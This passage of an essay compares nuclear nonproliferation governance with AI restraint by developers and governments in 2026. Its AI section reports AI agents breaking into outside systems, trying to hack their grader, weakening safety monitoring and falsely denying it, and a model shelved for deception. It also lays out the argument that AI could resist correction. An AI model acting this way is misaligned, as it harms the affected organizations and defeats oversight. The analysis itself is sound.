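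The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that tested a bomb before 1967. They promise to negotiate toward disarmament but have no deadline. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and receive access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. The New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* notes that these unequal rules cause some resentment. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and any member can leave on three months' notice.

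The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a system called safeguards to check whether states are keeping their promise not to build nuclear weapons. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors audit it by measuring samples, sealing containers and installing cameras. They aim to notice quickly if a state diverts enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

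An audit can detect only the loss of material that a state has declared. Iraq was able to run a large secret program in the 1980s, partly at a site inspectors visited, because they looked only at what it had declared. The 1997 Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit undeclared places and test for traces of nuclear material, but states don't have to accept it. The agency can't punish violators. Its board of 35 governments can report them to the Security Council, where each of the five recognized nuclear states has a veto.

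Safeguards can also make the treaty partly self-enforcing. A government that suspects its neighbor of having a bomb has less reason to build its own if inspectors can confirm that the neighbor has none. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* cites this kind of information as one reason to think the treaty works.

### Fissile material as a chokepoint

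Only about 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enriching uranium to about 90% uranium-235 usually takes thousands of centrifuges, which need special metals, precise engineering and rare skills. The other route is to make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment removes the difficulty of obtaining either material.

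In 1974 India tested a bomb using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what to sell and under what conditions. Each government licenses its own exporters, and the group cannot force a government to refuse a sale. The members decide by consensus, but some have more influence than others. In 2008 the United States persuaded the other members to exempt India, which still had not joined the NPT.

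Countries can trade in reactors without spreading nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) argues that a nuclear power industry brings closer monitoring and makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions. A country that imports its reactors and fuel has more to lose if its suppliers cut it off.

### Why the superpowers restrained their friends

The United States promised to defend allies such as Japan, West Germany and South Korea, which gave them less need for their own bombs. It also pressed them not to build any. Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* attributes the strictness of American policy to fear that one new nuclear state would lead to many more, especially after China's first test in 1964.

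Andrew Coe gives another explanation in Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (2019), a discussion of the book. He and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded. Suppose that when a superpower lets its friends have the bomb, it gains 2 and the other superpower loses 5. Each would like to make an exception for its own friends, but if both do, each ends up with 2 − 5 = −3, compared with 0 if neither does. Each can therefore hold back as long as the other does, like the two countries that share the Great Lakes in Barrett's example.

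There is some historical evidence for collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with a bomb, and a committee advising President Johnson concluded that the United States needed Soviet cooperation to stop the spread. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, and Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon the site.

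### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea began a secret weapons program in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw about 20,000 of its troops. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that going ahead would endanger the whole relationship, including military support and loans for nuclear power. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975 and canceled the French purchase the next year.

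Taiwan was harder to stop. It started working toward a bomb after China's test. In the late 1970s it gave in to American demands to end its reprocessing work, but it later resumed the program in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States with evidence of the program. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor.

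Both governments depended on the United States for their survival, so Washington could threaten them with something worse than going without a bomb. The treaty alone had not stopped Taiwan, which had ratified it in 1970. These are clear cases of hegemonic enforcement, but few states depend so heavily on a single protector.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were rivals with secret enrichment programs, and neither had joined the NPT. Both had military governments until the 1980s. Scholars disagree about whether either decided to build a bomb, but Brazil's air force dug a deep shaft that looked suitable for testing one.

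Their new civilian presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites, including the plants that had been secret. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, that sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. Later that year they accepted IAEA safeguards. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

The mutual inspection system between Argentina and Brazil is the best example of polycentric governance in nuclear history. The two rivals designed their own verification, and the International Atomic Energy Agency then checked the results. Export restrictions had made both programs slower and more expensive, and the new governments wanted foreign technology and credit, but no great power imposed the arrangement. It was also a fairly easy case because the two countries had not fought a war against each other since the 1850s, so each gave up little security by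 opening its plants. India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars since 1947, have no comparable system.

### The Khan network and North Korea

The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for a European enrichment consortium. In 1975 he returned to Pakistan with stolen designs and knowledge of which companies made the parts. Pakistan bought many of these parts individually from Western firms, which it often could because export rules covered complete machines but not their components.

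The United States cut aid to Pakistan in the late 1970s. It restored the aid after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet forces. Pakistan could build a bomb by the late 1980s and tested several in 1998.

Khan meanwhile sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His network ordered parts from manufacturers in Malaysia and other countries with weak controls and shipped them through Dubai. It also supplied Libya with a bomb design. In October 2003 the American and British governments arranged the interception of a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its program two months later. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. The network evaded export controls for more than fifteen years because a supplier outside the exporters' group could reproduce what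 its members refused to sell.

North Korea is the only country that has joined the NPT and then left it to build nuclear weapons. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium declarations did not match their samples. The United States considered bombing its reactor in 1994, but a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. Under an agreement that year, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

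CSIS notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards. But a state can acquire much of the knowledge and equipment as a member and finish the work after leaving, as North Korea did. North Korea had almost no trade with the United States to lose, and China, its main trading partner, never applied enough pressure to endanger its government.

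### Iran

Iran, an NPT member, hid an enrichment program until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the council imposed a series of sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers to accept strict limits and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran then gradually exceeded them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

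Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 98% of the effort needed to reach weapons-grade 90%, according to the standard formula for enrichment work. Natural uranium contains 993 other atoms for every 7 atoms of uranium-235. Reaching 60% means removing about 988 of those 993, and reaching 90% means removing only about 4 more. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of 60% uranium before the 2025 strikes. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure, if Iran enriched it further and could build a working device.

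On June 12, 2025, the IAEA board declared that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on June 13. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

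Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. Israel and the United States attacked again on February 28, 2026, and a ceasefire followed on April 8. In June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, but the nuclear talks it called for had made too little progress by the August deadline, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

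The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia and China voted against, so the council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November, President Donald Trump said the United States did not need a deal with Iran, according to the association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The next day, the IAEA reported that vehicles were regularly moving near the tunnels where Iran probably keeps its enriched uranium. The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is.

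Trump still defends the bombing as necessary. It destroyed centrifuges, and there is no verified evidence that Iran has moved toward a bomb since. But American intelligence agencies had already assessed in March 2025 that Iran was not building one. Inspectors could measure the uranium then, but now nobody outside Iran can confirm where it is. Iran has also gained a stronger reason to want a deterrent. The 2015 deal limited the program for several years without these disadvantages, and it came about when Russia and China supported sanctions.

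Earlier attacks had mixed results too. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Syria is not known to have rebuilt, but Iraq responded with the larger secret program that inspectors missed.

### What limited the spread?

The historian Francis Gavin gives American policy most of the credit for the limited spread of nuclear weapons. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he argues that treaties, alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive attacks were linked parts of a single American effort aimed at both friends and enemies. On this view, the NPT was partly a tool of American policy.

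As part of that effort, the United States imposed sanctions in 22 cases after a weapons program had started, and they succeeded in only three. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that this figure is misleading because it leaves out leaders whom the threat of sanctions deterred from starting a program. Suppose ten leaders value a bomb at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and each would lose 7.5 if sanctioned. Only the three who value it at 8 or more start a program, and sanctions do not stop any of them. The success rate of imposed sanctions is then zero, although the threat deterred seven leaders.

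In Miller's data for 1950 to 2000, states that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start programs after the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. South Korea and Taiwan also fit the argument, because they started their programs before those laws existed and so had not expected sanctions. However, the Nuclear Suppliers Group began coordinating export controls at about the same time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of those controls from that of sanctions.

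The treaty, by contrast, may look more effective than it is. Suppose 90 of 100 states never want a bomb and join, while the ten that might want one stay out and five of them build it. No member then has a bomb and half the outsiders do, even if the treaty changed no state's decision. Statistical studies that try to correct for this have reached different results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether the data can settle the question at all. Comparing members with outsiders can also understate the treaty's effect, since an outsider may feel safer without a bomb when its neighbors have promised not to build one.

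Perhaps few governments wanted the bomb in the first place. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that most leaders do not, even when their countries could build one, and that those who do tend to combine intense fear of an enemy with great national pride. Sweden and Switzerland support this view, because both explored nuclear weapons and gave them up without a formal guarantee from a superpower. Japan and West Germany are weaker evidence, since nobody knows what they would have wanted without American protection. Coe also disputes the fear that each new nuclear state would lead several more to build the bomb. Seven states had acquired or tested nuclear weapons by 1974, and the United States still stopped most of the others, so this effect cannot have been very strong.

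Most states probably never tried to build nuclear weapons because they had little demand for them, but South Korea and Taiwan did try, and stopped under American pressure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped by making such pressure easier to justify and giving inspectors the right to enter nuclear facilities, though its effect can't be measured separately.

### Polycentric governance or hegemonic enforcement?

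The rules and inspections are polycentric. States made the treaty, an international agency checks compliance, exporters run their own group, and Argentina and Brazil inspect each other. In the hardest cases, though, dominant states did most of the enforcing, and they also decided when not to enforce. The United States tolerated Israel's weapons, gave Afghanistan priority over stopping Pakistan's program, and obtained an exemption for India.

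None of this amounted to central control, because the United States could not command the Soviet Union and needed its help to restrain everyone else. The United States had great influence over states that depended on it but little over North Korea.

Six states have built nuclear weapons since Kennedy's warning, fewer than he feared. The same spread would be disastrous for a technology that let each new owner end civilization on its own. The nonproliferation system could tolerate failures because the new owners were governments with territory to lose, and none has used its weapons.

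### False alarms and luck

Limiting the number of nuclear states does not by itself prevent the existing ones from using their weapons. They have more than 12,000 warheads, about 90% of which belong to the United States and Russia. No higher authority controls these weapons. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, mainly because of fear of retaliation and a growing sense that using one would be unacceptable.

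On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Somebody had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. Fighter planes took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, but he was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

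On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Tensions were high, and the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He distrusted the new system and thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

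Some see such incidents as proof that civilization survived by luck, while others see systems with enough checks to catch errors. The 1979 case supports the second view, because independent sensors exposed the mistake as their designers had intended. The 1983 case is more worrying, because Petrov relied on his own judgment and another officer might have passed on the warning. Even then, his superiors would have had to decide whether to launch, and Soviet radar would soon have shown no incoming missiles.

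The absence of nuclear war so far rules out only a high yearly risk. The world has had at least two nuclear powers for 77 years. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 5% each year, the chance of avoiding one until now would have been only 2%. At 1% a year it would have been 46%, and at 0.1% it would have been 93%. The record is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of 1%, which would make nuclear war more likely than not within the next 70 years.

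### New START and the review conference of 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next?* (2026) describes the expiry as ending nearly half a century of such treaties between the two countries.

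Verification had mostly ended earlier. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia stopped sharing data in 2023. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year without verification. Trump said the idea sounded good but apparently never gave a formal answer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that he wants a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

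The expiry therefore did more to remove the legal limits than to change what each side could see of the other's arsenal. Russia said in February that it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. This simple self-enforcing arrangement is fragile because each side has to estimate the other's warhead numbers without inspections. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) says both countries may deploy more weapons, though they have agreed to keep talking.

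The expiry also weakened the nuclear powers' side of the NPT bargain shortly before the treaty's members met in New York for their five-yearly review. The conference ended on May 22, after four weeks, without an agreed statement. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) points out that this was the third failure in a row. The main dispute was over a paragraph on Iran's violations that the United States insisted on including. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on improving the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime".

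The failure changed no member's legal obligations, and governments at the conference still expressed general support for the treaty. A member's withdrawal would do more damage. In September Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), and members of parliament were still debating withdrawal in November. If Iran left, the IAEA would lose its main legal basis for demanding to see the missing uranium.

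## Artificial intelligence in 2026: many developers, partial restraint

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, and no treaty comparable to the nuclear one limits what they may build. In 2026 the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model on safety grounds, and the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from a model's training before publishing the model. The American companies held back for weeks or months while rivals kept working. Governments can regulate developers that operate or sell on their territory, but no international body can stop a developer.

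### Who can build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train very large models, as do Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China.

Far more people can use a powerful model than can build one. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret and run the models on computers they control, so they can refuse a request or cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and nobody can recall the copies. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and train it further, which can remove its safeguards.

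The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the frontier by some months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest of them in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). This lag gives defenders a head start, because a dangerous ability usually appears in a model whose developer can restrict it before it appears in an open-weight model, which nobody can restrict.

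Building a frontier model requires three scarce things:

- **Advanced chips** are the strongest chokepoint. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a chip, the H200, that earlier rules had kept out.
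- **Large data centers** hold tens of thousands of chips or more and use as much electricity as a city. They are expensive and hard to hide.
- **Talent** is the weakest chokepoint, because people can change employers and countries. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

These chokepoints restrict training much more than use. Every nuclear bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, but one training run can supply a model to everyone who downloads it.

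### Which dangers depend on the least careful developer

AI is a weakest-link hazard in some respects and not in others:

| Danger or protective measure | What decides how safe people are | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon | The least careful developer able to build such a model | Weakest link |
| A system that escapes control and is too strong for anyone to stop | The least careful developer able to build such a system | Weakest link |
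| AI-assisted hacking | How fast somebody finds and repairs flaws, and how well each organization protects itself | Mixed |
| Job losses and electricity use | The sum of what many companies and users do | Additive |
| Research into making AI safe | The most successful team, if it publishes its methods | Best shot |

The weakest-link group contains only developers above some level of capability, because a careless company with a weak model endangers few people. The group grows as computing gets cheaper and methods spread. Defenses also affect the danger. An escaped system may fail if defenders have better AI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects well-built systems to be among the best defenses against badly built ones (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A model that could help make a biological weapon is less dangerous if its user cannot do the laboratory work or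 get past DNA screening.

Partial restraint can leave much of the risk in place. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 9.6%. If six of them become ten times safer and the other four change nothing, that chance falls only to 4.5%, and the four account for most of what remains.

### The case for extinction risk and the doubts about it

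The argument that AI could cause human extinction has four main steps. Developers may build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, including designing better AI. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend. A system with other goals would have reason to resist correction and gain resources, because both help with almost any goal. If it were capable enough, people could not stop it, and it might kill them deliberately or as a side effect.

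Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5%. Such figures show that the worry is common among specialists, but there is no record of past cases from which to calculate the risk.

Parts of the argument now have some evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacking targets unrelated to their assignment and trying to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That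 would be less than 1% of annual world GDP, far below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization, but Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing if safeguards do not improve.

Doubters especially question the last step. In 2025, Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that extinction would be extremely difficult to cause by any of these means, because people are numerous, widely dispersed and adaptable, but they could not rule it out. An AI system would also have to keep itself running without human help. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions adopt new tools slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time to correct failures. The Hugging Face breach weakens that argument, because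 the agents entered a company's systems without its permission.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Selected organizations could use it through a program called Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

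No law required Anthropic to wait, and it lost sales by restricting the model. The restriction did not last long. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Defenders had gained about two months, which was not enough. Later in June, Five Eyes intelligence agencies warned that attacks on advanced systems should be expected within months rather than years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than a hundred other companies issued a similar warning about hospitals and water plants.

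OpenAI later took a similar approach. On September 1 it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability by OpenAI's own standards. It planned to release the model widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI may have copied its rival or reacted to its own test results. Either way, by September two competing companies had accepted that a model could be too good at hacking for immediate general release.

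### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further later that month and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

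OpenAI was under unusual pressure. In late August it had admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On September 12 Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed within hours. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and either a delay or another breach could worry investors.

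No rival is known to have waited for OpenAI. Six weeks after the news, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied it a few days later. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor. OpenAI's decision kept a worse model off the market, but the pause did not produce a clearly safer one.

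Anthropic also slowed down, pushing back its release schedule and delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Many employees at both companies believe that their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. Delaying training, unlike delaying release, also reduces the risk from models that a company uses only internally.

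### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot could not restrict its customers in the same way because it planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It released the model on October 23 and the weights on November 4.

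This is in one respect the most encouraging of the company decisions, because Moonshot accepted a worse score in a market where developers compete on scores. But it may have wanted to look responsible, since American security agencies had accused it the month before of copying American models. The protection is also limited, because a skilled user can train the published model on the missing material. In mid-November Alibaba launched its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights. Withholding the weights keeps control of a model with its developer, but a company may do it only to charge for access.

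### The cryptography findings

In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that Mythos Preview had helped find. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack threatened systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

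The companies handled later findings very differently. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it.

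VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused, but two people quoted anonymously in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* say that all three did. According to one of them, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November.

On December 2 the NSA publicly urged organizations to move to newer encryption. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

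The two companies found the weaknesses separately, which supports her view and Bostrom's doubts about secrecy. But secrecy can give people time to repair systems. Both companies plan to move their systems to the newer encryption by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

This was the best-coordinated restraint of the year, and it began with a government request. The NSA is now considering stricter rules, including security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. The Jerusalem Post could not establish whether these rules would be legally binding or who would enforce them. They would not apply to a Chinese laboratory that made the same discoveries. VandeHei also reports that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, so the government may have influenced some seemingly voluntary decisions more than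 outsiders can tell.

### Late disclosure

For several bodies to restrain AI, they need to find out quickly when something goes wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

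Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. ABC News reported on October 20 that in two further cases agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied it.

Publishing these cases let others learn from them. Amodei wrote that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it, and acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. But three months is a long delay when the leading developers may release two generations of models in half a year. AI developers also lack the reliable feedback that players had in the laboratory games, and mostly see what their rivals choose to reveal.

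### What national laws require

On September 29 Trump and the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to keep strong internal controls, let an independent auditor check them, and have a board committee review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Two months later, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

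California's binding law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so an episode like the Medicare breach could fall outside the rule unless it met another part of the definition. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for these companies.

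The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The law covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed another part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems, which mostly concern AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Some will now apply from December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and others from August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The postponement shows that legislators can back away from a rule before it takes effect, but it did not remove the duties most relevant to a catastrophe.

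China requires companies to register public AI services and assess their security before launch, with a strong emphasis on political content. Its government could probably stop a domestic developer more easily than any Western government could, but it has not used that power to slow AI development generally.

### International bodies

International institutions mostly test models, collect evidence and hold meetings:

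| Institution | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security institutes | Britain, the United States, Japan and others, but not China in their joint network | Test models, usually by agreement with the developer |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts from around the world | Publish assessments |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Discuss policy |
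| AI summits | Governments and companies | Collect voluntary promises |
| Incident hotline | The United States and China | Exchange warnings |

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. Governments have also held AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India since 2023. At the British summit, China and the United States both signed a declaration that recognized the possibility of catastrophic harm. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. In Paris the next year, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration.

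None of these bodies can inspect a developer against its will or order it to stop. States have more power. The EU can threaten to close its market, as members of the Montreal Protocol did to non-members, but a developer can choose to stay out of it. In 2024, Meta withheld some models from Europe because of uncertainty about European rules, but released them elsewhere. The United States can cut off foreign developers' supply of chips, even chips made abroad if the factory uses American technology. This is hegemonic enforcement through a chokepoint. So far, Washington has used it mainly to slow China down rather than to make Chinese developers meet a safety standard.

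### Mutual adjustment at home, rivalry abroad

The American companies take account of one another. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes plans that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published by July. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the federal government's role. According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, the companies were also discussing a shared standards body before Amodei's September essay. In that essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The White House accord, with its independent auditors, followed 17 days later.

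Amodei thinks competition can spread good practice. When people choose Anthropic over a rival because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the rival, and he says the rival then almost always becomes more interested in the policy. This "race to the top" is a real mechanism of polycentric governance, but the evidence for it comes from an executive describing his own strategy. He now also wants a law under which the government could block the training or release of a model, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one.

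Critics distrust rules that the leading companies help to design. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can afford compliance costs that small ones could not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the positions of five developers and found that their proposals varied and lacked clear rules. These criticisms are good reasons to keep the companies from writing the law, but they do not make voluntary restraint more reliable.

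Competition law is another obstacle. If rivals agree to delay their products, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. Companies can exchange safety methods fairly easily, but they have more difficulty agreeing to delays that would slow the race.

The United States and China adjust to each other mainly as rivals. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called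 it one factor among several. The two governments still agreed later in September to set up the incident hotline.

China's progress limits how long American companies can hold back alone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. If the lead were six months, two 90-day pauses would use it up unless Chinese developers also slowed down. If distillation is the main source of their progress, slower American releases would slow them too. But if it is only one factor among several, an American slowdown would soon put China ahead, and the safety of the most capable models would then depend on companies that did not sign the accord.

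## Does safety from AI require concentrated control?

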